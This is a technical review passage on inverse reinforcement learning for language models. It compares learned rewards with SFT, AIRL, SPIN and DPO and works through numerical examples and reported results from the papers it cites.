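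Suppose the demonstrator answers a prompt with completion A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. With β = 1, the log-probabilities −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30 are rewards that explain this behaviour, but so are 2.64, 1.39 and 0.70, which are each 3 higher. Only the gaps between rewards are fixed, at about 1.25 between A and B and 0.69 between B and C, and even those double if β is 2.

A perfect imitator would assign the same probabilities as the demonstrator, so a developer could calculate the rewards from them. Training a new policy on those rewards with the same β returns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The developer can also optimise harder by halving β in the policy step, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The new policy would beat the demonstrator if A is correct and the others are occasional mistakes. But this needs no learned reward either, because the developer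 could sample several answers from the imitator and prefer those with the highest probability.

These rewards reflect the demonstrator's habits as well as aims. If the demonstrator opens 70% of letters with the same greeting, the formula gives that greeting a higher reward, whether or not readers like it.

Language-model methods often assume instead that the demonstrator is a starting model π₀ whose probabilities have been multiplied by exp(r/β), as in the derivation by Cai and colleagues. The reward is then β log(π_E/π₀) plus a constant. If the starting model writes A 70% of the time, B 10% and C 20%, the ratios are 1, 2 and 0.5, and the rewards are 0, 0.69 and −0.69. B is now the best answer although the demonstrations haven't changed, so the choice of starting model can decide which answer gets the highest recovered reward.

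Soft-optimality is a strong assumption about people. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a demonstrator who always takes the best action reveals nothing about how the other actions compare. A demonstrator who only wrote A would give B and C a log-probability of minus infinity, even if B were nearly as good and C were gibberish. Many datasets also contain just one answer per prompt, which isn't enough to estimate probabilities like 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A reward network and a model trained by SFT both have to infer such preferences from similar prompts.

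The two networks may make that inference differently. The derivation assumes perfect knowledge of the demonstrator and an unrestricted reward. With limited data, a learned reward could generalise better than the SFT model's probabilities, particularly if its form keeps it from copying the demonstrator's habits or if pretraining gave the reward model knowledge that the SFT model lacks. A sensible test is to compare the learned reward with the SFT model's log-probabilities, or with the log-ratio of its probabilities to the starting model's. If the learned reward ranks answers no better than these do, learning it added nothing.

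### Why a finished judge can't train another model

In the adversarial loop, the best possible judge outputs

D(y | x) = π_E(y | x) / (π_E(y | x) + π(y | x))

where π is the current generator. If the generator writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the judge outputs 0.58, 0.40 and 0.33. These scores correctly encourage A. Once the generator reaches 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, every output is 0.5. A fresh model trained on this final judge would get the same reward for every answer and learn nothing.

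A judge saved from earlier in the run mostly provides information about the generator at that time. Its log-odds, log D − log(1 − D), equal log(π_E/π), the log ratio of the demonstrator's probabilities to that generator's. Using them as a reward with β = 1 multiplies a model's probabilities by π_E/π and rescales them. For the old generator, this gives exactly the demonstrator's probabilities. But if a new model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the same reward moves them to about 0.53, 0.08 and 0.38. The new model still writes C almost four times as often as the demonstrator, because the judge's penalty was the right size for the old generator, which overused C only a little.

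In practice, training stops before equilibrium and judges are imperfect, so the final judge may retain some useful preferences. But the fact that its score helped in training doesn't necessarily mean the score can be reused.

AIRL tries to keep something that survives equilibrium. In Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the discriminator has the form

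D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

The policy's probability π(a | s) is already known, so the network only has to learn f. When the policy matches the demonstrator, D is again one half everywhere, but this now requires exp(f) = π_E, so f = log π_E. In the example with three completions, f would end at −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. The developer can keep f and discard the rest.

But f is still a log-probability, so it rewards the demonstrator's actions without identifying the goal behind them. If a demonstrator went left around a wall, f rewards going left even after someone moves the wall. To separate the goal from the route, Fu and colleagues split f into a reward g, which depends only on the current state, and a shaping term, which depends on the current and next states. They proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state,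 the transitions are deterministic, and the states are sufficiently connected.

They first tested this in small random worlds with 16 states and 4 actions. The state-only version found the true reward, while the unrestricted version found a shaped one. After they changed the transition rules, the shaped reward led to policies only slightly better than random.

Their harder test used a simulated four-legged robot. They learned a reward from the healthy robot, then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy. With the state-only reward, the disabled robot learned to turn and crawl on its hind legs, scoring 130, compared with 316 for training on the true reward. A policy that GAIL had learned on the healthy robot scored −59 on the disabled one. GAIL and unrestricted AIRL had performed about equally well on the healthy robot, at 1,359 and 1,239, so success there didn't predict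 transfer. However, the GAIL comparison reused the old policy on the disabled robot rather than training a new one with GAIL's discriminator.

The state-only restriction also lowered AIRL's score on a simulated running robot whose body did not change, from 1,840 to 892.

For text, restricting the reward to a function of the state barely limits it. The state after a token contains that token, so the reward can still favour any choice of token after any prefix. The connection condition also fails. It requires chains of states in which neighbours can follow from the same earlier state, but each prefix has only one possible predecessor, so no chain can link prefixes with different predecessors. Fu and colleagues' guarantee therefore provides no way to separate a writer's aims from their habits.

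Shaping is less dangerous in text than in robotics, because the rule for adding tokens doesn't change when a developer switches to a new model. But a reward for text still has to generalise, because the new model will have different flaws and new prompts may require things that the demonstrations never covered.

### Choosing among finished answers

Best-of-N sampling tests a reward without training the generator on its own outputs. The model writes N answers, the reward scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Any gain comes from the selection, so this avoids the main difficulty in comparing SFT with a full inverse RL run, where on-policy training could also explain the gain.

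In an early test of this kind, *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) used GPT-4's answers to harmlessness and helpfulness prompts as demonstrations. They trained a GPT-2 model for harmlessness and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for helpfulness. They trained their preferred judge to tell the SFT model's samples apart from samples of the same model before SFT, rather than to tell demonstrations apart from the model's answers.

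They trained the judge on the small model's samples from before and after SFT because GPT-4, which wrote the demonstrations, differs from a small model in many ways unrelated to quality. A judge could learn to recognise GPT-4's verbs or formatting, and would then be of little use for choosing among the small model's answers. Comparing the SFT model with the demonstrations would be worse, since SFT has already narrowed the difference in quality and the judge would have more reason to rely on style. When publicly available reward models scored the results, the judge trained on samples from before and after SFT selected better answers than judges trained directly on the demonstrations.

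Sun and van der Schaar then used GPT-4 to compare the selected answers with those of the SFT model. On harmlessness, the selected answers won 67.7% of comparisons and lost 17.6%. On helpfulness, they won 93.2% and lost 2.9%. A reward trained on human preferences gave similar results on helpfulness (94.3% wins) but weaker ones on harmlessness (48.6%).

This is decent evidence that the score tracked quality, at least as GPT-4 assessed it. But GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations, so part of the gain may reflect GPT-4's bias toward its own style. Training on the SFT model's samples doesn't fully prevent this, because the small model acquires some of that style during SFT.

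The result also doesn't show that the reward contained more information than the SFT model did. The formula for the best judge gives an ideal score here of log π_SFT − log π₀, which a developer could calculate from the two models without training a judge. This score is higher for answers that SFT made more likely, so choosing the highest-scoring answer extends the change SFT was already making. That works well if SFT has mostly been improving the model and hasn't finished doing so.

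Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, paired demonstrations with the model's own answers and repeated the process over several rounds. This work produced the rise from 5.37 to 6.60 on MT-Bench. They also tested the reward separately on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, so guessing would get half of them right.

| RewardBench category | SFT model | SPIN, round 1 | Inverse RL, round 1 | Inverse RL, round 2 |
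|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37.3% | 31.0% | 83.4% | 79.6% |
| Hard chat | 50.1% | 55.7% | 58.6% | 62.7% |
| Safety | 62.2% | 61.7% | 50.2% | 48.9% |
| Reasoning | 74.1% | 26.8% | 81.7% | 87.9% |
| Average | 55.9% | 43.8% | 68.5% | 69.8% |

The learned reward tracked quality well in ordinary chat and reasoning but did no better than chance on safety. The demonstrations were general dialogues, which may contain few cases where the better answer is a refusal. The reward would therefore be of little use for training a model on dangerous requests, although its average in the table looks good. Most of the gain came in the first round.

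The SPIN column shows that a signal can be useful for training even if it measures quality poorly. After one round, SPIN's implicit reward ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly, yet the model SPIN produced had improved on MT-Bench. This implicit reward sums log-ratios over tokens, so length may distort its rankings, which means the comparison somewhat favours the separate reward network. Still, the comparison is one of the few signs that a separate network can generalise better than the model's own probabilities when both learn from the same demonstrations.

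In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, using demonstrations from a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The reward's agreement with held-out human preferences rose over successive rounds. The smaller model's win rate against the demonstrator rose from 24% after SFT to 33%. These demonstrations suit reward recovery unusually well, because the larger model had itself been trained with reinforcement learning on a reward learned from human preferences. Its probabilities should therefore roughly reflect that reward, as soft-optimality requires, but this assumption may not hold for human writers.

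### Recovering a reward that is already known

Checking a recovered reward directly requires knowing the true one, so Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, trained their own demonstrators. They took a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had been through supervised fine-tuning and trained it with reinforcement learning on one of five existing reward models. They then used the resulting model as the expert and tried to recover the reward from samples alone.

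For each prompt, their reward network receives one answer from the expert and four from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and has to pick out the expert's. If R(y) is the network's score, the probability it gives to answer i is

exp(R(yᵢ)) / Σ exp(R(yⱼ))

where the sum covers all five answers. Training raises this probability for the expert's answer. The best score is log(π_E/π₀) plus a constant for each prompt, as in the derivation with a starting model.

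The recovered scores matched the true reward's ranking of answers well, with Spearman correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 across the five reward models. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the lowest value, but its results table has it as the highest.) Given two answers, the recovered and true rewards scored the same one higher 84% to 88% of the time. With more data, the correlation rose from 0.79 at 5,000 pairs to 0.89 at 50,000.

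Beigi and colleagues then froze the recovered reward and trained a new policy on it, starting again from the model before reinforcement learning. This policy won 46% to 49% of comparisons against the expert, where 50% would mean that GPT-4 had no preference. They also compared it with two methods that learn no separate reward. The recovered reward gave a win rate of 48.1% in this comparison, and SFT on the expert's answers gave 38.5%. DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, reached 49.6% when it treated the expert's answers as the better ones.

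The starting model scored 2.15 on the true reward and the expert scored 4.55. SFT closed 68% of that gap, the recovered reward 94% and DPO 99%. DPO has no separate reward network, so the advantage over SFT didn't depend on having one. Unlike SFT, both DPO and the recovered reward used the starting model's answers as negative examples, which may explain most of the difference.

The experiment gives good evidence of quality tracking, because the researchers knew the true rewards and used a range of them. It is weaker evidence of reusability, because the new policy started from the same model that had supplied the negative examples. For that model, a reward of log(π_E/π₀) leads back to the expert by construction, however well or poorly it reflects the task. In the example of the saved judge, the same kind of score corrected the old generator perfectly but failed on a model with different flaws.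 Beigi and colleagues report that their method works about equally well with two other model families, but that doesn't test whether a reward learned from one model can train another.

This method also needs answers from an earlier version of the expert, which ordinary demonstrations lack because nobody can sample a human writer as they were before learning to write well. Here the researchers could sample the expert's earlier version, so the comparison mostly isolated the effect of the reward.

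### Token rewards from two SFT checkpoints

If a perfect imitator contains the reward, an SFT model should contain an approximate one. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) extract a reward for every token from an SFT model and use it to improve that model further.

Their starting point is inverse soft-Q learning, a form of inverse RL that learns action values instead of a separate reward. Treat the language model's logits as action values Q(s, a), and define the value of a prefix as V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over all tokens a. The model's log-probability is then Q(s, a) − V(s). Without discounting or an extra penalty on the reward, inverse soft-Q learning maximises, averaged over the demonstrations,

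Σ [Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_{t+1})] − V(s₀)

Adding and subtracting V(s_t) in each term turns the sum into Σ log π(a_t | s_t) + V(s₀), since the value after the last token is zero. The two V(s₀) terms cancel, leaving the SFT objective. SFT is therefore a special case of inverse soft-Q learning, and the rewards it implies satisfy

r(s, a) = log π_SFT(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

where s′ is the prefix s with the token a added. The log-probability of each token is therefore a shaped version of its reward.

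SFT doesn't determine r, which Li and colleagues call the task reward. Adding the same number to every logit after some prefix changes V without changing any probability, so SFT doesn't push V towards any particular value. Their ablation is consistent with this, since results got worse for all four models when they tried to undo the shaping by putting V back into the reward. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's win rate against the SFT model fell from 61.0% to 53.9%.

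The log-probability alone isn't a useful reward either. Maximising log π_SFT on the model's own samples, with an entropy bonus to keep its outputs varied, amounts to on-policy distillation with the model as its own teacher. The model is already at the optimum of that objective. Without the bonus, training moves the model towards its most likely answers, which are often too short because every extra token lowers the total log-probability.

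Li and colleagues therefore use the difference between two checkpoints,

r̂(s, a) = log π_SFT(a | s) − log π_half(a | s)

where π_half is the model after half of the SFT examples. They train on 100,000 demonstrations from Open-Orca, then apply REINFORCE with this reward to the model's own answers to the same prompts. The table gives the results on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the judge and 50% meaning no change from SFT.

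| Model | Difference between checkpoints | Final log-probability only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 60.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 57.3% | 46.6% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 61.0% | 44.5% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 66.7% | 50.6% |

Across this and two other sets of prompts, the reward based on the difference between checkpoints won 55% to 67% of comparisons, while the log-probability alone won 40% to 51%. On MT-Bench, scores rose by 0.2 to 0.5 points over SFT. So the reward that follows from the theory didn't help, and the one that did relies on a baseline the theory doesn't require.

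Because of the baseline, the reward measures what changed in the second half of SFT. Suppose a good answer has a probability of 0.5 at the halfway point and 0.6 at the end, and a bad answer has the remaining probability. Multiplying each final probability by its ratio to the halfway probability (1.2 for the good answer and 0.8 for the bad one) and rescaling gives about 0.69 and 0.31, so the model moves further in the direction SFT was taking it. Li and colleagues found that a checkpoint near the middle works best, since a very late one leaves too little difference to learn from and a very early one makes the reward noisy.

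The gain probably shows that SFT left room for improvement along this path, and that training on the model's own samples is one way to use it. It doesn't show that the method found information about the task that SFT had missed, because both checkpoints come from the same run on the same demonstrations. Longer SFT, or combining the two checkpoints' logits during generation, might capture part of the gain. Li and colleagues compared their method with other ways of learning from demonstrations, but not with these two.

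Correcting exposure bias isn't an obvious explanation either. If SFT doesn't prepare a model to recover from its own mistakes, the checkpoints' probabilities after those mistakes may be unreliable for correcting them.

Whether the model received the reward at each token or only at the end made a large difference in some cases. Li and colleagues also tried summing the same reward over the whole answer and giving it at the end. For the Mistral model, this lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 61.0% to 46.6%, worse than no further training. In plain REINFORCE, both versions give the same update on average, since a token can't affect earlier rewards. The token-level version is less noisy, which may be why it did better.

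Two further theorems from Li and colleagues add little support for the reward. One bounds the reward's error by the policy's error, but it assumes a penalty that the equivalence with SFT leaves out. With that penalty, the reward at the solution is whichever one is penalized least. If the penalty is the sum of squared rewards, every token gets zero, which is as uninformative as a judge that always outputs one half. The other theorem guarantees a gain in true reward of at least the gain in r̂ minus twice the answer's length times the largest error in r̂ for any token. For 500 tokens and a largest error of 0.1, that subtracts 100, far more than any plausible gain.

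There is a little direct evidence that the reward tracks quality. In a worked answer about overtime pay, Li and colleagues changed the correct multiplier of 1.2 to 2.2. The reward dropped at the wrong digit and changed little for most other tokens. They didn't measure the reward's accuracy on a larger set of errors, so this example doesn't show how often that happens. They also didn't test whether the reward is reusable, since they applied each pair of checkpoints only to the model that had produced it.

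## When learning a reward reduces to maximum likelihood

If the reward behind a set of written demonstrations is the demonstrator's log-probability plus a constant, learning that reward and optimising a model against it may only produce the model that SFT would have found. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove several results of this kind and then try to explain why results in practice differ. Their experiments use human preferences between pairs of answers instead of demonstrations, so applying their explanation to inverse RL requires a further step.

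### Why neither factor should add information

Suppose a developer trains a judge on a file of demonstrations. The data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, implies that this training can lose information about the demonstrator but cannot add any to what is in the file. The model's own samples add none either, because they come from the model's weights and a random number generator, and their scores come from the judge. With unlimited computation, the developer could calculate the best policy for the judge's scores directly, without samples.

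The argument doesn't apply if the judge is a larger model with knowledge of its own. The inequality also limits only what a perfect learner could extract from the data. Real training extracts less, and one procedure may extract more than another.

Swamy and colleagues also doubt the usual argument for training a model on its own samples. Several of them had proved that interaction prevents compounding errors in control problems, and Swamy's thesis still defends that result. But they don't think learning to recover from mistakes obviously explains the gains in text generation, because a language model can't delete what it has written. This objection is stronger for the short summaries they study than for reasoning models.

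### When two stages of training equal one

In preference data, a person compares two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the person prefers answer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and r is the reward.

The standard two-stage method first finds the reward r that makes the recorded preferences most probable. It then uses reinforcement learning to find the policy that maximizes average reward plus an entropy bonus. This policy gives each response y a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). A one-stage method replaces r(y) with log π(y) and fits the policy π to the preferences directly, which is DPO without its reference model.

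Suppose there are only two answers, and people prefer A to B three times out of four. Reward learning sets r(A) − r(B) to log 3. Reinforcement learning then makes A three times as likely as B, so their probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. The one-stage method sets σ(log π(A) − log π(B)) to 0.75, which gives the same probabilities.

Swamy and colleagues prove that this holds in general if the possible rewards are exactly the functions log π(y) for the available policies. Both methods then maximise the same likelihood over the same functions, so the best reward is log π(y), where π is the best policy. Reinforcement learning turns this reward into a policy proportional to exp(log π), which is π itself.

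Besides matching classes, the theorem assumes that both stages find the exact optimum and that there is no reference policy. A second version includes a reference policy and shows that the two-stage method gives the same result as DPO. This version also assumes that the model class contains the best policies overall. Neither theorem depends on how many preferences there are or which answers they cover.

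Swamy and colleagues remark that a similar argument works for SFT. Maximum-entropy inverse RL maximises the average of r(x, y) − log Z(x) over the demonstrations, where Z(x) is the sum of exp(r) over all answers to prompt x. If r is a model's log-probability, Z(x) is 1 and log Z(x) is 0, so the objective becomes the average log-probability of the demonstrations, which is the SFT objective.

If the classes don't match, the result can change. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers, a starting model that gives them equal probability, and a single demonstration. SFT moves all the probability to the demonstrated answer. Inverse RL with a reward limited to the range from 0 to R gives that answer a probability of exp(R/β)/(2 + exp(R/β)), or about 0.79 if R/β is 2. The limit on the reward keeps the probability of the other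 two answers above zero.

### Self-play fine-tuning

SPIN trains a model on demonstrations and its own answers without a separate reward network. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, describe it as a game between two versions of one model. In each round, the old model p_old answers the prompts. For a demonstration y and an old answer y′, the margin is

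m = λ [log(p(y)/p_old(y)) − log(p(y′)/p_old(y′))]

where p is the new model and λ controls how far it moves. The margin grows as training makes the demonstration more likely relative to the old answer. The new model minimises the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−m)), then becomes the old model for the next round.

In the game, one player looks for a score f that is higher on demonstrations than on the old model's answers. The other player looks for the policy that scores best under f without moving too far from the old model. That policy is proportional to p_old × exp(f/λ). If f has the form λ log(p/p_old), the policy is p itself, so a single update to p updates both the score and the policy.

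In 2024, Chen and colleagues applied SPIN to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already been through SFT on a collection of dialogues, using 50,000 prompts from that collection. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, and its MT-Bench score rose from 5.94 to 6.78. Two further epochs of SFT improved the benchmark average by less than 1%.

Li and colleagues arrived at nearly the same algorithm from inverse RL. They maximised the same likelihood as Cai and colleagues, but wrote the reward as a log-ratio between the model and a reference model. The gradient is then

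average of ∇log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over demonstrations − average of ∇log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)) over the model's own answers

They treat SPIN as the special case in which the model generates answers once and trains on them for a whole round. Their own method generates new answers more often. The table shows average benchmark scores for the same Mistral-based model, which started at 59.48 in their evaluation.

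| New answers generated | After 2 epochs | After 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Once every 2 epochs (SPIN) | 60.32 | 61.02 |
| 5 times every 2 epochs | 60.71 | 61.03 |
| 8 times every 2 epochs | 59.85 | 60.25 |

Fresher samples made little difference here, which suggests that the gain didn't come from training on the model's current mistakes. However, the model may not have changed enough in two epochs for its old answers to become out of date.

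### Why the own-sample term cancels

Swamy and colleagues prove that a simplified SPIN has the same expected gradient as SFT. The simplified version replaces the logistic loss with the linear loss −m and samples answers from the current model. The old model's probabilities are constants, so they drop out of the gradient. Leaving out λ, the gradient is

−(average of ∇log π(y) over demonstrations) + (average of ∇log π(y′) over own samples)

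The first term is the SFT gradient. Writing out the second as a sum over all possible answers gives

Σ π(y′) ∇log π(y′) = Σ ∇π(y′) = ∇ Σ π(y′) = ∇1 = 0

The second term is the REINFORCE gradient with the same reward for every answer, so on average it does not change the policy.

For example, suppose the model writes A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and training lowers the log-probability of whatever it writes. Each A lowers A's logit by 0.2 units, and each B raises it by 0.8. Since A is four times as common as B, the changes cancel on average, and the samples contribute only noise.

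This proof needs no assumptions about matching classes or exact optimisation. It also applies to the gradient in Li and colleagues' paper if the answers come from the current model, because the gradient's second term has the same form. On average, their inverse RL update is then an SFT update.

### What the logistic loss changes

The second term cancels only when the answers are sampled from the current model, but SPIN uses the old model's answers throughout a round. Once the new model differs from the old one, the second term is no longer zero and lowers the probability of those answers. With a linear loss, it would keep lowering that probability without limit, so Chen and colleagues chose the logistic loss.

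The logistic loss multiplies each pair's gradient by σ(−m), where m is the pair's margin. At the start of a round, every margin is 0 and every weight is one half, so the first step is on average a smaller SFT step. Later, training concentrates on the pairs that the model has separated least. A pair with a margin of 2 has a weight of 0.12, while one with a margin of −2 has a weight of 0.88. The model's answers no longer all receive the same reward, so they can affect the result even if they are fresh.

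The logistic loss changes the path of training more than its destination. Chen and colleagues prove that if a round finds the exact optimum, the new model's probabilities are proportional to

p_old × (p_demo/p_old)^(1/λ)

where p_demo is the demonstrator's distribution. With λ = 1 the new model equals the demonstrator, as it would after perfect SFT. They acknowledge that this puts a ceiling on what SPIN can achieve. Any advantage over SFT therefore has to come from how the two methods behave with limited data and imperfect training.

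A λ below 1 makes the model overshoot. The formula implies that each round trained to the exact optimum multiplies the error in the log-odds between two answers by 1 − 1/λ. With λ = 0.25, the error triples and changes sign. Real rounds stop well short of that optimum, but overshooting might help explain why SPIN's MT-Bench score collapsed in the second round in Zeng and colleagues' comparison.

### Two ways to use the same preferences

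To see where the equivalence fails, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. They used about 93,000 pairs of summaries in which people had marked the better one.

The offline method applied DPO to these pairs. The online method first trained a reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT checkpoint. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. Both methods used the same loss and hyperparameters, and the main comparison also matched the number of gradient steps, so only the training pairs differed.

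GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones, and the online method's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher across runs with different amounts of preference data. Online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels.

This careful comparison doesn't separate the effect of on-policy training from that of the learned reward, because the online pairs contain the model's own summaries and also take their labels from a learned reward. Exposure bias is also an unlikely cause, since the summaries are shorter than the 128-token answers for which Zhao and colleagues found almost no average benefit from student prefixes.

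### The explanations they reject

Swamy and colleagues consider five explanations before offering their own. One is that a model's own samples are valuable in themselves. They reject this with the information argument, but that argument is a weak reason to reject an explanation of how imperfect training behaves.

Another possible explanation for the gap is that offline DPO doesn't keep the model close enough to its reference policy. But all the runs in the main comparison used the same form of regularisation, and in other studies, adding a penalty to DPO for moving away from the reference policy didn't fully close the gap.

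Training on a model's own samples might also make optimisation easier even if the samples add no information, just as filling in more squares makes a sudoku easier though its solution is already determined. To test this, the researchers nearly tripled the number of posts used for online training, with labels from the same reward model, but the win rate barely changed.

A fourth explanation is that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. The researchers built a narrower dataset in which the SFT model wrote all the summaries and GPT-4o chose the winners. Online training still improved a model already trained with offline DPO on this data.

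In the same experiment, however, online training starting from the SFT model did only about as well as offline DPO. Both methods now trained on the SFT model's own summaries, DPO with GPT-4o's labels and online training with labels from the learned reward. Because the gap disappeared, the result suggests that who wrote the summaries mattered a good deal in the main comparison. This evidence is only suggestive, since GPT-4o also judged the results, which may have favoured the model trained directly on its labels.

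Imperfect optimisation may also matter more than the researchers allow. Online training improved both the win rate and the objective that both methods approximate, which combines the likelihood of the preferences with a penalty for leaving the reference policy. Exact offline optimisation of that objective would have left nothing to improve. Swamy replies in his thesis that optimisation is equally imperfect for both methods, but using the same settings on different data doesn't guarantee equal errors.

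The evidence supported the last of the five explanations, that reward models generalise better than policies. A reward model that gives the whole summary one score predicted held-out preferences better than one that sums token log-probabilities, and DPO's implicit reward did worst. The three ranked in the same order in best-of-N selection when N was large enough. Swamy and colleagues accept the pattern but think it needs its own explanation, since all three started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same data.

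### Simple rewards and complicated policies

Their explanation relies on a generation-verification gap, meaning that for many tasks, a function that checks an answer is simpler than one that produces a good answer. Neural networks also tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. A reward model can therefore learn to check answers from less data than a policy needs to learn to write them.

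Reinforcement learning then finds a policy that does well under this simple reward. The policy may be complicated, but finding it requires only computation, not more human data. Together, the two stages search only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas offline training searches all policies.

Swamy's thesis uses a maze to illustrate this. Suppose a known maze has 100 cells, one of which is the goal, and each cell allows four moves. The reward only has to identify the goal, so there are 100 possible rewards. A policy chooses a move in every cell, so there are 4¹⁰⁰ possible policies, or about 10⁶⁰, and only about 100 of them are optimal for some goal. In the finite-class guarantee for SFT, the number of demonstrations grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. That logarithm is about 4.6 for the rewards and 139 for the policies, so learning the goal and then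 planning a route could take roughly a thirtieth of the data needed to learn a policy directly.

This is consistent with the information argument, because the advantage comes from an assumption about which rewards are plausible, so it doesn't require the samples to supply any information. Swamy and colleagues prove that if reinforcement learning finds the exact optimum for each simple reward, the two-stage method selects the maximum-likelihood policy among those that are optimal for simple rewards. In principle one could search that set directly, but they know of no practical way to do so without learning a reward and optimising it.

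DPO doesn't get this advantage, even though its formula contains a reward. Its implicit reward comes from the policy's logits, which behave like action values. In the maze, an action value has to reflect the route from the current cell to the goal, so learning it is about as hard as learning the policy.

On this account, the improvement comes from the learned reward, and training the model on its own samples is just a convenient way to optimise that reward. The reward doesn't need to contain anything that isn't in the data.

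### Tests of the hypothesis

Swamy and colleagues first checked whether judging summaries is simpler than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one the same size, and a larger one did no better. Larger policies, however, produced better results.

A follow-up experiment made writing easier by limiting summaries to two words and 5 tokens. A policy that makes only a few choices is about as simple as the reward, so under the hypothesis, online training should no longer help much. It improved the win rate by about 1 point at most.

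Another test made judging harder by using ROUGE-L as the reward. ROUGE-L measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary that the model never sees. To judge a summary accurately, the reward model would have to infer the reference, and a model that could infer the reference could also output it. Online training did not improve on offline DPO, although another epoch of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

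Both results fit the hypothesis, but other explanations predict them too. A 5-token summary gives the model few chances to make mistakes in its own text, so the on-policy explanation also predicts a small gain. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model may have learned the hidden references badly, and training on a poor reward shouldn't help under any explanation.

The hypothesis also implies that the advantage should disappear with unlimited preference data, since offline training could then learn the policy completely. But the advantage stayed about the same when the amount of data changed. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the dataset was far too small for it to disappear. They may be right, but then this experiment could not have produced evidence against their hypothesis.

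### Later challenges

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) disputes one part of the explanation. It proves that an implicit reward, like the one in DPO, can learn to verify answers without the model learning to generate them. Suppose training raises a correct answer's probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ and lowers a wrong answer's from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁰. The log-ratios now rank the two answers correctly, but the model will almost never write either of them.

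The paper tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every node of a graph once and return to the start. They are easy to check but believed to be hard to find. Models with implicit rewards learned to recognise valid cycles accurately but couldn't generate them. The difficulty of generating answers therefore doesn't explain why implicit rewards often rank answers worse than separate reward models do. Swamy and colleagues' wider claim could still be true, since a model that only ranks answers well isn't yet a good policy.

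Even where checking an answer is simpler in principle than writing one, it may be too hard for a small model to learn. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to evaluate its own answers, with limited success, and training the policy with the resulting judge brought no improvement. The main experiments used a judge with 32 billion parameters. Judges trained on the policy's own answers also worked better than judges trained on answers from a weaker or a stronger model, which suggests that the policy's own samples can help by improving the reward.

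*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives a way to measure how much a judge can help a particular model. If two of the model's answers differ in quality by Δ and the judge picks the better one with probability q, taking the judge's pick beats choosing at random by Δ × (q − ½) on average. If Δ is 0.4 and q is 75%, the gain is 0.1. The gain disappears if the model's answers become equally good, or if training leads the model to produce answers that the judge can rank no better than chance.

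For some tasks, models may even generate better than they verify. *The Future of Facts* (2026) discusses earlier work that found such cases, and cites evidence that the usual assumption that verifying is easier than generating is fragile when verifiers are imperfect.

### From preferences to demonstrations

Swamy and colleagues expect their explanation to apply to learning from demonstrations too, and they cite cases in which inverse RL beat SFT as further evidence. But the explanation is supposed to account for these cases, and other causes could have produced them. The researchers did not run their own experiments on demonstrations.

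A preference label shows the reward model which of two answers is better, while a judge trained on demonstrations learns only which answer came from the demonstrator. The judge's ideal score is the log-ratio of the demonstrator's probabilities to the generator's, which depends on both and may be as complicated as either. A judge biased toward simple functions will find a simple difference between them, but that difference could be length or formatting. For the hypothesis to apply to inverse RL, the simple differences also have to be the ones that matter for quality.

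Some theory supports using a verifier when demonstrators vary. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a paper on robotics, relies on a theorem by Setlur and colleagues about tasks with several different correct solutions. If a policy imitates n varied expert solutions, its shortfall in reward shrinks no faster than 1/√n, whereas with a verifier the shortfall can shrink as 1/n. Using 100 times as much data would therefore cut the shortfall by at most a factor of 10 with imitation, but could cut it by a factor of 100 with a verifier. However, the theorem's verifier learns from solutions marked as right or wrong, and ordinary demonstrations don't include such marks.

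Experiments that did use demonstrations give the hypothesis mixed support. Zeng and colleagues' separate reward network ranked answers much better than SPIN's implicit reward, as the hypothesis predicts. But in Beigi and colleagues' experiment, DPO came slightly closer to the expert than reinforcement learning on a recovered reward. The hypothesis predicts the opposite, unless the researchers had enough data to learn the policy directly.

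## Inverse reinforcement learning without the model's own samples

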